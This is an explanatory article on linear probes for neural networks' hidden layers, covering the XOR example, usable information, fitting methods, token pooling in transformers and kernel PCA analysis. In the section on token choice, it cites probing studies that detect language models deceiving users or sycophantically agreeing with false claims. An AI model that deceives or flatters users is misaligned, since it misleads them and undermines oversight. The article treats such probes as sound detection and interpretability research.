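# Linear Probes on Hidden Layers: What They Show About a Neural Network's Decisions

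## What is a linear probe, and what question does it answer?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's inner activity to find out what they can predict from it. The network is already trained and stays fixed. The researcher runs a set of examples through it, records the numbers that one inner layer produces for each example, and trains the probe to predict something from those numbers alone. This can be the label the network learned to predict or some other property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. Suppose a probe on the fifth layer of an image classifier correctly tells cats from dogs in 90 percent of new pictures, while a probe on the first layer does so in 60 percent. The difference between cats and dogs is then easier for a simple classifier to detect at the fifth layer than at the first.

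People who train probes usually also want to know how the network reaches its decisions. Much of the literature on probes is a debate over how much a probe's score reveals about that.

### Layers, activations and flat boundaries

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and returns another. A layer consists of units that work in parallel. Each unit multiplies each incoming number by its own weight, adds up the results, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. The output is the unit's activation. A very common choice of function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The lecture slides *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* work through a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6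 and 0.1, the total is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.50 = 0.87, which a ReLU would leave unchanged. A layer's representation of an input is the list of its units' activations for that input.

The layers before the last one are called hidden layers because the training data give a target output for the last layer but not for the others (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016, *Deep Feedforward Networks*). We therefore have to measure a hidden layer to learn what it holds.

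A linear classifier is about the simplest kind of classifier. For two classes, it computes one weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant, and picks the first class if the result is positive and the second if it is negative. The points where the result is zero form a flat boundary: a line if there are two activations, a plane if there are three, and a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent, if there are more. For more than two classes, it computes one sum per class and picks the class with the largest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the linear probe as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations, W and b are the weights and constants that the probe learns, and g turns the sums into a prediction. Classes are linearly separable if flat boundaries can divide them without error.

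### Four points and a hidden layer

Four inputs are enough to show what a hidden layer can do for a linear classifier. Each input is a pair of numbers, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and its label is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. This rule is called exclusive or (XOR). The points (0,1) and (1,0) have label 1, and (0,0) and (1,1) have label 0. The four points form a square when plotted, with equal labels at opposite corners.

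No straight line separates the two labels. A line classifies each point by the sign of s = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b. The values of s at (0,1) and (1,0) add up to w1 + w2 + 2b, and so do the values at (0,0) and (1,1). A separating line would need one of these totals to be positive and the other negative, which is impossible because they are equal. A line can classify at most three of the four points correctly, for example by cutting off the corner (0,0) and getting (1,1) wrong.

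Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville solve the problem with a hidden layer of two units, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).

| Input (x1, x2) | XOR label | h1 | h2 | h1 − 2·h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A linear probe on this layer can classify all four inputs correctly by computing h1 − 2·h2 and comparing it with 0.5. Before the ReLU, the four inputs are at (0,−1), (2,1), (1,0) and (1,0), all on one straight line with the label-1 points in the middle. Along a straight line, a weighted sum can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay level, so a probe there would still get at most three of the four right. The ReLU changes the −1 to 0, which moves that point off the line and lets a linear probe separate the two labels.

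### Why a later layer can be easier to read

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, found that probes on deeper layers of image classifiers tended to make fewer errors. They noted that this seems to conflict with the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. It states that if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where the mutual information I measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A layer computes its activations only from the layer before it, so it cannot contain more information than that layer about the picture or its correct label.

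A linear probe measures how easily a flat boundary can separate the labels, which is different from how much information about the label a layer contains. The XOR network shows the difference. If the four inputs are equally likely, the input carries 2 bits. The hidden layer carries only 1.5 bits, because it maps (0,1) and (1,0) to the same point. The label needs 1 bit, and both the input and the hidden layer determine it completely. Yet the best linear classifier gets three of the four cases right on the input and all four on the hidden layer, because the hidden layer has rearranged the points so that a flat boundary can separate them.

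Alain and Bengio make the same point with a picture of a lion, printed once as an image and once as the file's raw code. The code holds at least as much information, but a person on the savannah could recognize the lion in time only from the image.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this intuition into a definition. Choose a family V of permitted predictors, say all linear classifiers. Penalise a predictor by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average penalty that any member of V can reach when it has X to work with, and H_V(Y|∅) the lowest it can reach without X. The usable information is the difference:

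I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

This is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible predictor, and roughly what a linear probe estimates if V contains only linear classifiers. For XOR, the raw inputs hold zero bits of linearly usable information about the label, while the hidden layer holds one full bit. The best a linear predictor can do on the raw inputs under this penalty is to give every point a probability of one half, because a line that gets three points right is penalized more for its one confident mistake than it gains on the others.

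Xu and colleagues describe usable information as violating the data processing inequality. They give the example of decryption, which adds no information to a text but makes it far easier to use. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the same measure to datasets, says there is no violation because no new information appears. The disagreement is only about wording, since the inequality holds for mutual information but not for usable information.

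A poor probe score does not show that a layer lacks the information. The raw XOR inputs, for example, fully determine the label, yet a linear probe fails on them. Linear probes can also miss information in real networks. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work from 2021 in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes, across multiple languages.

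### Where the method came from

Researchers looked inside networks well before anyone spoke of probes. Barez and colleagues recount that in 1991 Jeffrey Elman applied principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main patterns of variation in data, to the hidden layer of a small network as it processed sentences word by word.

Scoring each layer against a label came later. Montavon, Braun and Müller did this for networks that recognise handwritten digits in *Layer-wise analysis of deep networks with Gaussian kernels* (2010). They used kernel PCA, a version of principal component analysis that also picks up nonlinear patterns. They then measured how well a simple classifier could identify the digit from only the few strongest patterns in a layer. One reason for doing this was that a deep network can perform reasonably well even when its first layers do something wrong, and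 measuring one layer on its own can expose the fault. They extended the work to more datasets and larger networks in *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks* (2011).

By 2014 people who built image classifiers were reusing the layers of one network for other tasks. In Alain and Bengio's account, Donahue and colleagues reused features from the last few layers of a trained network for a new task. Yosinski and colleagues looked for the layer where features stop being general and become specific to the training data, and found that the change happens gradually over several layers. Training a new classifier on an existing network's activations is most of what a probe does, but the aim here was a working classifier rather than a measurement.

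Alain and Bengio made the measurement their aim and called the classifiers "probes". They compared them to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once. Each probe learns its own weights without altering the network. They acknowledged that their work was related to that of Montavon, Braun and Müller but called their own analysis very different, because they fitted the classifier directly to a layer's activations without first reducing them to their strongest patterns.

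Language researchers independently developed much the same method. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces their version to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language system. Many such studies followed, most of them between 2016 and 2019, according to Barez and colleagues.

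### What a probe predicts

A probe need not predict what the network predicts, a point that language studies made clear but image studies could leave implicit. In Belinkov's example, the network judges whether a text is positive or negative, while the probe predicts each word's part of speech. Alain and Bengio also allowed for this, since their general question about a layer can be asked about any property the researcher chooses.

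Even for the network's own task, a probe can be trained to predict either the correct label or the label the network gives. These differ on exactly the examples the network gets wrong. For instance, a probe for the correct label may correctly classify a picture as a cat when the network goes on to answer "dog". Someone who wants to explain the network's mistakes needs a probe for the network's label at least as much as one for the correct label.

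Changing the target can reverse a comparison between layers. If the target in the XOR network is x1 instead of the XOR label, a linear probe on the input gets all four points right, because x1 is one of the two numbers it receives. A linear probe on the hidden layer gets at most three right, because that layer maps (0,1) and (1,0) to the same point.

### Readable, dominant, used

People may cite a high probe score as evidence for three different claims about a layer. Adding one unit to the XOR network is enough to distinguish these claims. Suppose the hidden layer also has a unit h3 = ReLU(100·x1), which the output ignores, so the network still computes h1 − 2·h2.

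The weakest claim is that a property is readable, or decodable, from a layer, meaning that a probe predicts it well on examples it did not train on. If a probe on a layer can sort the words of new sentences into nouns and verbs, the part of speech is decodable from that layer. In the enlarged XOR layer, a probe can still read the label perfectly by giving h3 a weight of zero, and another probe can read x1 perfectly from h3 alone.

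A property is dominant if it lies along the directions in which the layer's activations vary most, where a direction is a fixed weighted combination of the units. In photographs of cats and dogs, pose and lighting may change the pixels far more than species does. If so, species is not dominant in the pixels, even if a classifier can find it there. In the enlarged XOR layer, the variance of h3 is 2,500, against 0.5 for h1 and less than 0.2 for h2. The dominant direction is therefore almost purely x1, and the XOR label lies in the small remaining variation. The kernel PCA method addresses whether a property is dominant by withholding the weaker patterns from the classifier.

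The strongest claim is that the network uses the property, meaning that changing the property inside the network changes the output in the way we would expect from that property. For example, the choice between "a" and "an" in English depends on the first sound of the next word, not its spelling, hence "an hour" but "a university". *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) first looks for a direction in a language model's activations that carries this sound, then separately tests whether the model uses that direction to choose the article. The second step requires an intervention, which is an edit to the activations during a run. In the XOR network, editing h3 never changes the output, so the network doesn't use the value of x1 in that unit, even though it is readable and dominant there.

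Something close to this happens in working language models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that the relation between a concept and the broader one above it was linearly decodable in all four models it studied. In two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, the directions that encoded this relation also influenced the model's word predictions fairly strongly. In Qwen3 14B, decoding often worked reasonably well, but the directions influenced predictions only weakly.

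Belinkov writes that early researchers largely assumed a network uses the information a probe finds. Some thought this assumption was safer for linear probes than for complicated ones, which might compute a property that the network itself never extracts. Their reasoning has some merit, because each unit in the next layer also starts with a weighted sum, so the next layer could extract anything a linear probe can in a single step. Whether it does depends on the network's learned weights, which probing does not examine.

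## How is a linear classifier fitted to a hidden layer?

Alain and Bengio fitted a separate probe to each layer. A finished network is easy to keep fixed, but they also probed networks that were still learning. In that case, an ordinary training program would send the probe's errors back into the network and push the layer toward features that the probe can use. An instruction such as stop_gradient in the TensorFlow software library prevents this.

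### The probe and its loss

From the activations h_k of layer k, the probe computes

f_k(h_k) = softmax(W·h_k + b)

The weights W and constants b give one score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Training adjusts W and b to minimize the cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

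The last step is to test the trained probe on held-out data. Alain and Bengio considered the results more meaningful than the loss on the training data. They mostly reported the error rate instead of the cross-entropy, because people usually care about the error rate.

Held-out examples can still be too similar to the training examples. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) used pairs of prompts that share a question, and kept both prompts in a pair on the same side of the split because the probe could otherwise have recognized the question's wording. *Refit the Probe* (2026) took many positions from each sequence, so it kept all positions from a sequence on the same side of the split.

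### Why convexity matters

The probe's training loss is convex in W and b, which means that the loss halfway between any two settings is never higher than the average of their two losses. As a result, if no small change to W and b lowers the loss, it is already as low as possible. The training loss of a deep network is not convex, and two runs that start from different random weights can end at different losses.

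This helps us compare layers. If the probe on layer 5 reaches a lower training loss than the probe on layer 4, the difference comes from the activations, not from the layer 4 probe getting stuck in a bad solution.

The guarantee covers only the training loss, and a probe with the lowest training loss can still do badly on new examples. There may also be no best setting to find. For example, a probe on the XOR network's hidden layer can use the score c·(h1 − 2·h2 − 0.5), which classifies all four points correctly for any positive c. The loss is 0.31 for c = 2 and 0.00005 for c = 20, and it keeps falling toward zero as c grows. *Condition Number Analysis of Logistic Regression* (2018) notes that the problem has no optimal solution whenever the data are separable. The weights then grow without limit, but *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proved that their direction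 approaches that of the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest examples.

Training data are often separable with language models, because a layer can have several thousand units and a probe's training set may have fewer examples than that. A flat boundary can then usually separate the examples however we label them. Researchers deal with this by stopping training early or penalizing large weights. Alain and Bengio stopped early in their experiment on handwritten digits, using 10,000 validation images to decide when. A penalty on the squared weights keeps the problem convex and gives it a single best set of weights.

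### Layers with too many features

Layers of image networks can be very large. A layer typically produces a grid of positions with a fixed number of channels at each. A channel applies the same weights at every position, so it responds to the same pattern anywhere in the picture. A layer with 28 × 28 positions and 512 channels has 401,408 activations, and a probe for 1,000 classes needs one weight per activation for each class. The first few layers of Inception v3, an image classifier that Alain and Bengio studied, have a few million activations, so a single probe could need more storage than the whole network.

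They reduced the number of features in two ways. For ResNet-50, another image classifier, they pooled each channel over all positions, for instance by averaging. For Inception v3, they kept 1,000 activations chosen at random, the same ones for every picture. The table applies both methods to the 28 × 28 × 512 layer, assuming 4 bytes per parameter.

| Features the probe receives | Number | Probe parameters | Storage | What is lost |
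|---|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | 401,408 | 401,409,000 | 1.6 GB | Nothing |
| Average of each channel | 512 | 513,000 | 2 MB | Where each pattern appears |
| 1,000 random activations | 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 4 MB | The other 400,408 values |

Averaging discards position and hides how concentrated a pattern is. An activation of 784 at one position and zero elsewhere has the same average as an activation of 1 at all 784 positions. Random selection preserves exact values and their positions, but it keeps only about two of the 784 positions for each channel, so a probe could easily miss a small object.

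Neither method treats all layers equally. In Inception v3, 1,000 features were a quarter of the activations at one place but only about 0.23% of the 426,320 at another. Alain and Bengio wrote that there was no simple "fair" solution, but they considered the probes relatively comparable because 13 of the 17 were at places with more than 100,000 activations. In ResNet-50, pooling gave the probes on the last layers eight times as many features as those on the first, because the number of channels rises from 256 to 2,048 across the layers they probed.

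Another option is to learn a projection onto fewer dimensions, but the projection matrix can take up even more storage than the probe. Using fewer features also reduces the risk that a probe merely memorizes its training examples.

### Saving the activations first

Training a probe usually takes several passes over the data. A frozen network gives the same activations every time, so it is faster to run the network once and save them. Alain and Bengio could process about 100 pictures a second through ResNet-50, compared with 6,000 a second when they read saved activations from disk. At those speeds, ten passes over a million pictures would take about 28 hours through the network. Running the network once to save the activations and then making ten passes from disk would take a little over three hours.

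Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) worked the same way in their experiments on image models in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. They averaged the activations over positions before saving them, but a single batch of 512 pictures still took up about 144 megabytes for a fairly small model, because they measured activations at so many places in it.

### Which tokens to read in a transformer

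Most recent probing work concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of blocks. Each block produces a list of activations, called a vector, for each token. A probe that classifies a whole text needs a single vector, so the researcher has to choose one token's vector or combine several.

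Many researchers fit the classifier to the last token's vector. In a model that writes from left to right, a token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last vector can depend on the whole text. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, predicted the truth of answers and the sentiment of reviews from the last token. In all three models they tested, using the last token separated the labels better than max pooling, which takes each unit's highest value over all tokens.

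The last token does less well on long passages. In *PoolBench*, Agarwal (2026) compared 19 ways of choosing or combining tokens on 17 concepts and three models, mostly with passages of 300 to 500 tokens. The last token had an average AUROC of 0.764 and the best method 0.780. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking). The gap looks small partly because nearly every method did well on the easiest concepts. On six concepts of medium difficulty, the best method led the last token by 0.042 to 0.113.

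Which tokens a probe should use depends on where the evidence is in the text. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes to detect conversations in which a lot is at stake for someone. The evidence can be anywhere in such a conversation, and averaging the probe's scores over all tokens gave an AUROC of 0.774, compared with 0.687 for the last token alone. For sycophancy, here meaning that the model agrees with a user's false claim, the last token did best because the replies followed a template and differed only near the end. A third option is attention pooling, where the probe learns how much weight to give each token. In one sycophantic reply, the probe put 38 percent of the weight on the word that repeated the user's claim.

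For a linear probe that is already trained, averaging the scores is the same as scoring the average vector. If a text has n tokens with vectors x_1 to x_n, then

(1/n) · Σ (w·x_j) = w · ((1/n) · Σ x_j)

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines its mean-pooled linear probe by the left-hand side. Training can still produce different probes, depending on whether a researcher uses one average vector per text or treats every token as a separate example. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues compared both methods, as well as using the last token alone, in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) and chose the average for their probes of true and false statements.

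Averaging the vectors across tokens adds nothing in one common design, where the same claim appears twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and the probe takes the difference between the two versions as input. The vectors before the last token are identical in both versions, so they cancel out. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that the difference between the averages is then the last-token difference divided by the length of the text.

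Researchers also have to leave out tokens that reveal the label. Bajwa and Poesio created examples of deception by instructing the model to be honest or deceptive. A probe given the instruction could have detected just the word "deceptive", so they used only the tokens of the reply. They also dropped the formatting tokens that mark speakers' turns in the high-stakes conversations. These were the same in both classes and made up 53 percent of the tokens in that training data.

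Formatting tokens can also be the right place to read a hidden layer. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict, before a model wrote anything, whether it would solve a problem. They read the hidden layer at the formatting tokens at the end of the prompt, which come after the whole problem and before the answer.

### Which part of a block to read

A transformer block has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward module, which processes each token separately. A normalization layer before each module rescales that module's input. Both modules add their output to the residual stream, the running sum that passes from block to block.

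Interpretability researchers usually probe the residual stream. Odonnat and colleagues probed eight places in every block, in more than 144,000 evaluations, and found that the residual stream after the last block was rarely the best place to probe. They suggest probing the second normalization layer of a block about 60 percent of the way through a language model, and the feedforward module's inner activations in the last block of an image model.

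They wanted to find good features for new tasks. Explaining the network is a separate reason to read the residual stream, because the stream carries everything that later blocks receive from earlier ones.

Researchers should not use the test data to choose which layer or module to report, since the best of many scores is partly luck. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) chose the layer using separate development data. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) avoids the choice by reporting results for every layer, with all settings fixed in advance.

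### Scaling and the penalty on weights

Wang and colleagues train their probe for two classes by minimizing

−(1/N) · Σ log p(y_i | s_i) + α·‖w‖²

The training loss is the cross-entropy over N sentences s_i with labels y_i, plus an L2 penalty. The penalty is the sum of the squared weights times a constant α, which sets its strength and was chosen on the development data.

Because of the penalty, the fitted probe depends on the scale of the activations. If two units carry the same information but one varies over a range 100 times as wide, the probe needs only a hundredth of the weight on that unit to get the same effect. The penalty on that weight is a ten-thousandth as large, so the probe will rely almost entirely on the wider-ranging unit. Activation scale also differs between models. Sadeghi and Becker report an average within-class variance per unit of about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000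 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. The same α on raw activations would restrict the probe severely in the Llama model and hardly at all in the Gemma model.

The usual remedy is to standardize each unit by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed only on the training data. A linear probe can still draw the same boundaries, but the penalty favors different ones. Standardizing is now common, but *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) notes that most earlier work, including Alain and Bengio's, used raw activations.

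Published penalty strengths are hard to compare. Many papers give C, the inverse of the strength, so a smaller C means a stronger penalty. Odonnat and colleagues used C = 1, while *Temporal Preference Concepts* used 0.1. In the widely used scikit-learn library, C multiplies the summed loss instead of the average, and the penalty carries a factor of one half. C = 1 therefore corresponds to α = 0.0005 in the formula above with 1,000 examples, and to α = 0.00005 with 10,000.

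### Logistic regression or the difference of means

The method described so far is logistic regression (multinomial if there are more than two classes). When the target is a number, such as the share of attempts in which a model solves a problem, Lugoloobi and colleagues instead use linear regression with a squared-error loss.

For two classes there is an even simpler method, which needs no training. Average the activations of each class and subtract:

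w = μ₁ − μ₀

The probe's score for a new example is w·h, where w is the difference between the class means. This choice of w doesn't account for how widely the examples of each class spread. Suppose the class means differ by 1 on each of two independent units, and the variance within each class is 1 on the first unit and 9 on the second. The difference of means weights both units equally, although the second is much noisier. The Fisher discriminant corrects for this, here by dividing each weight by the unit's variance, which gives weights of 1 and 1/9. If the values within each class follow a bell curve, this raises the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.77.

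Sadeghi and Becker connect the two methods in a single formula:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ · (μ₁ − μ₀)

Σ_W is the covariance within the classes, which measures how much each unit varies and how the units vary together, and I is the identity matrix. A very large λ gives the difference of means, and λ = 0 gives the Fisher discriminant. Logistic regression also finds the Fisher direction if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance and there is enough data. With fewer examples than units, Σ_W has no inverse, so the Fisher discriminant cannot be computed unless λ is positive.

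Neither logistic regression nor the difference of means is always better. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that they performed similarly on most styles of medical text, but on one style the difference of means was better in all four models, by 0.07 on average. Ying and colleagues chose logistic regression after comparing both. In Bajwa and Poesio's tests on new kinds of data, logistic regression did best for deception and high stakes, and the difference of means did best for sycophancy.

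### Why not a more powerful probe?

People repeatedly suggested that Alain and Bengio use probes with several layers. The two considered this premature, mainly because fitting such a probe is no longer a convex problem, so a poor score could be due to its training. They also found it convoluted, since a multi-layer probe has hidden layers that could themselves be probed. Language researchers raised another risk, that a complicated probe itself computes the property. For example, a probe with a hidden layer could solve XOR from the raw inputs.

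Researchers now often train a small multi-layer probe as a check on the linear one. In *Refit the Probe*, the multi-layer probe improved accuracy by at most about 0.75 percentage points at the layers that mattered, so the linear probe had missed little. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared the two probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, at its highest reasoning setting. The multi-layer probe was better at predicting whether the majority of five answers would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.64 for the linear probe. But it was worse at predicting the model's success rate on competition problems, where its predictions had a correlation of 0.11 with the true rates, against 0.40 for the linear probe. A more flexible probe can therefore do worse on the same activations, and its failure is weak evidence about what they contain.

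### A short recipe

1. Choose the probe target, and split the data into training, validation and test sets. Keep related examples together.
2. Freeze the network, run every example through it once and save the activations of each layer you want to compare.
3. Reduce each example to one vector per layer, using the same rule throughout. Leave out tokens that reveal the label.
4. Standardize each unit with the mean and standard deviation of the training set.
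5. Fit a logistic regression with an L2 penalty to each layer, and choose the penalty on the validation set. For two classes, also try the difference of means.
6. Measure each probe once on the test set, and report all layers or choose one on the validation set.

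## How does the kernel PCA version work, and what did it find?

The kernel PCA method tests whether a label is dominant in a layer. Montavon and colleagues gave their classifier only the layer's strongest patterns of variation and measured how its error fell as they added more.

### From activations to components

Kernel PCA works on similarities between examples. Run n examples through the network as far as the chosen layer, and let h_i be the activations for example i. The Gaussian kernel turns the distance between two lists of activations into a similarity:

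k(h_i, h_j) = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / (2σ²))

The similarity is 1 if the activations are identical and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets the scale: two examples at a distance of σ have a similarity of 0.61, and at 3σ it is 0.01. The similarities of all pairs fill an n × n matrix K. A standard computation, the eigendecomposition, splits this matrix into n components:

K = λ₁·u₁u₁ᵀ + … + λₙ·uₙuₙᵀ

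Each component u_i is a vector of n numbers, one per example. The vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The eigenvalue λ_i measures how much of the variation u_i accounts for, and the components are ordered from largest eigenvalue to smallest.

This method is principal component analysis (PCA) because the Gaussian kernel equals an inner product in an infinite-dimensional space. Splitting the kernel matrix K into its eigenvectors and eigenvalues gives the data's principal components in that space without computing the mapping into it. Strict PCA would first subtract the mean, but *On Layer-Wise Representations in Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, 2013) skips this step because it makes little difference when many components are used and may discard useful information.

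An ordinary principal component rises steadily along a straight direction, whereas a kernel component can rise and fall several times. Montavon's thesis plots the components for data drawn from a bell curve, and the leading ones vary slowly across the data while later ones oscillate faster. A classifier with only a few components can therefore draw only a simple boundary, and each further component lets the boundary bend more.

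### The error curve

The method then keeps the d leading components, U_d = (u₁ | … | u_d), and fits a linear model to them. For classification, this is the softmax model used in an ordinary probe, with U_d in place of the activations. The fit uses no penalty on the weights because a small d already keeps the model simple. The error curve e(d) shows the share of examples the model gets wrong at each d.

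The number of components, d, has to stay far below the number of examples, n. Alain and Bengio point out that a classifier trained on Gaussian kernel components can easily overfit when d is large. If no two examples have identical activations, a classifier that uses all n components can fit any labels, including random ones.

If a later layer's curve is lower than an earlier layer's at every d, the later layer makes the task simpler and allows it to be solved more accurately. If its curve is lower at small d but higher at large d, the layer has moved information about the label into the leading components but lost some of that information. If its curve is higher at every d, the layer has made the task harder.

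Montavon and colleagues chose the width σ from candidates based on the distances between pairs of examples. In 2011, they used the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of those distances. Basing the widths on distances keeps the overall scale of a layer from affecting the result, so layers of different sizes can be compared fairly. For each d, they kept the width with the lowest error, since the best width usually shrinks as d grows. In their experiments, the width had little effect.

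For numerical targets, Montavon and colleagues fit the model by least squares, and the error curve then has a direct interpretation. Write the labels as a list y, with −1 for one class and +1 for the other. The label contribution of component i is |u_iᵀy|, the size of the sum that results from multiplying the two lists entry by entry. It is large if the component is mostly positive for one class and negative for the other. Montavon's thesis shows that the squared error with d components is exactly the part of the label that lies in the remaining ones:

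n·e(d) = (u_{d+1}ᵀy)² + … + (uₙᵀy)²

### The XOR points again

The four XOR inputs are few enough to work through by hand. The table uses a width of 1 and gives the lowest error any linear classifier can reach with d components. The classifier can include a constant term (an intercept), which the published formula leaves out.

| d | Input: eigenvalue | Input: label contribution | Input: e(d) | Hidden layer: eigenvalue | Hidden layer: label contribution | Hidden layer: e(d) |
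|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.58 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.64 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.89 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the input, the leading component has the same value for all four points, so a classifier can only give them all the same label. The next two components carry x1 and x2. They have equal eigenvalues, so any two perpendicular mixtures of x1 and x2 would serve equally well. If the software returns x1 alone as the second component, e(2) is 0.5. If it returns a mixture of both, e(2) is 0.25. With the first three components, the classifier can draw any straight line through the square, but even the best line leaves one point wrong. The label lies entirely in the last and weakest component. Montavon and colleagues' 12-point toy data set has the same error curve of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.

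After the hidden layer, one component is enough to separate the classes. Its values are 0.45 for (0,0), 0.29 for (1,1) and 0.60 for the two points with label 1, so a threshold of 0.5 works. Because all the values are positive, a classifier without an intercept would give all four points the same label. It would need three components to classify them all correctly.

The hidden layer looks worse when judged by label contributions, because most of the label still lies in its third component. The classifier succeeds with one component because a threshold between 0.45 and 0.60 is enough, whereas a component contributes a lot only if it has nearly the same shape as the label. So whether a label counts as dominant can depend on whether we count classification errors or measure squared error.

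### Why a label should lie in the leading components

With four points, the fourth component is the last. If the data contained 100 copies of each point, the eigenvalues would be 100 times as large, and the label would lie in the fourth of 400 components, which we would call a leading component. *On Relevant Dimensions in Kernel Feature Spaces* (Braun, Buhmann and Müller, 2008) proves a similar result for a wide class of problems.

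They split the labels into two parts, y = G + N. G is the average label that one would expect for each example given its input, and N is random noise. Their theorem limits how much of G each component can hold:

(1/√n)·|u_iᵀG| ≤ C·λ_i + ε

Here λ_i is the i-th eigenvalue of K/n, C does not depend on i, and ε is small. Montavon and colleagues restate the result in this form. The eigenvalues of a smooth kernel usually fall quickly, so the contributions of G must too, and only the leading components can hold much of G.

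Each component, by contrast, receives about the same small share of the noise, because the components depend only on the inputs and have no special relation to random errors in the labels. A plot of the label contributions therefore tends to show a few tall bars at the left and then a low, flat floor. Braun and colleagues call the number of components above the floor the "relevant dimension" of the problem. On a standard two-dimensional test problem with banana-shaped classes, the test error was lowest with 34 components and rose when they added more.

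Braun and colleagues give two examples where the relevant dimension reveals a difference that the error rate doesn't. Both have 100 data points, and the best model had a normalized test error of about 44 percent on each. One target is a sine curve with 35 full waves, and the other is a simple curve with a lot of noise. They estimated a dimension of 50 for the sine curve and 9 for the noisy curve. The sine curve needed more data, and with 1,000 points the error fell to 2.4 percent. These dimension estimates are rough, since a second method gave 25 for the sine curve.

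The theorem requires G to be a smoothed version of some other function, where the kernel does the smoothing. Classification often violates this condition, because an accurate label jumps from one value to another at the class boundary, and a function smoothed this way never has a sudden jump. Montavon's thesis explains that such a label always looks high-dimensional, because it takes many high-frequency waves to approximate a jump. One remedy is to analyze only examples near the boundary. The other is to fit the logistic model and count classification errors, as the 2011 paper does.

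The estimate also depends on the kernel. A kernel that is too wide makes a problem look simple and noisy, while one that is too narrow makes it look complicated and nearly free of noise. The estimated noise may therefore be structure that the chosen kernel cannot represent.

### The experiments on digits and objects

Montavon and colleagues compared three kinds of network in 2010 and again in 2011. The plain network connects every unit to every unit in the next layer. The pretrained network has the same layout but first learned patterns in the images without labels. The convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image.

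In 2010 the researchers trained the networks to recognize handwritten digits on 45,000 MNIST images. They kept another 10,000 for the analysis, using 2,500 to compute the components and 7,500 to measure the error. In networks trained on the digits, both the error and the number of components needed fell from layer to layer.

They also fixed d at 16 and compared networks with different training. In a plain network with random weights, each layer made the digits harder to identify from 16 components. The first layers of an untrained convolutional network, and of the pretrained network before it had seen any labels, made them slightly easier to identify. A layer can therefore improve on the input even if the network has not learned the task.

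Montavon and colleagues next trained networks to recognize whether a digit was in its original position or had been rotated or flipped. The first layers of the convolutional and pretrained networks made the digits clearly easier to identify, although neither network had learned which digit was which. In the plain network, the digits became harder to identify than with random weights. The researchers attribute this to a single pattern that dominated the weights of its first layer.

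The 2011 study added a second collection, CIFAR, which has small pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The researchers converted these pictures to greyscale and used 10,000 images from each collection. They trained every network until its error rate on the training images was 2.5 percent, so that differences between the curves would not simply reflect how far training had progressed.

The label again moved into the leading components layer by layer, for all three networks and both collections. The networks differed in where most of the change took place, which the researchers measured at d = 10. On digits, the plain network began to separate the classes in its first layer, while the other two did most of the separation in their last layers. On CIFAR, the plain network did not separate the classes until its last layer, while the other two separated them over more layers.

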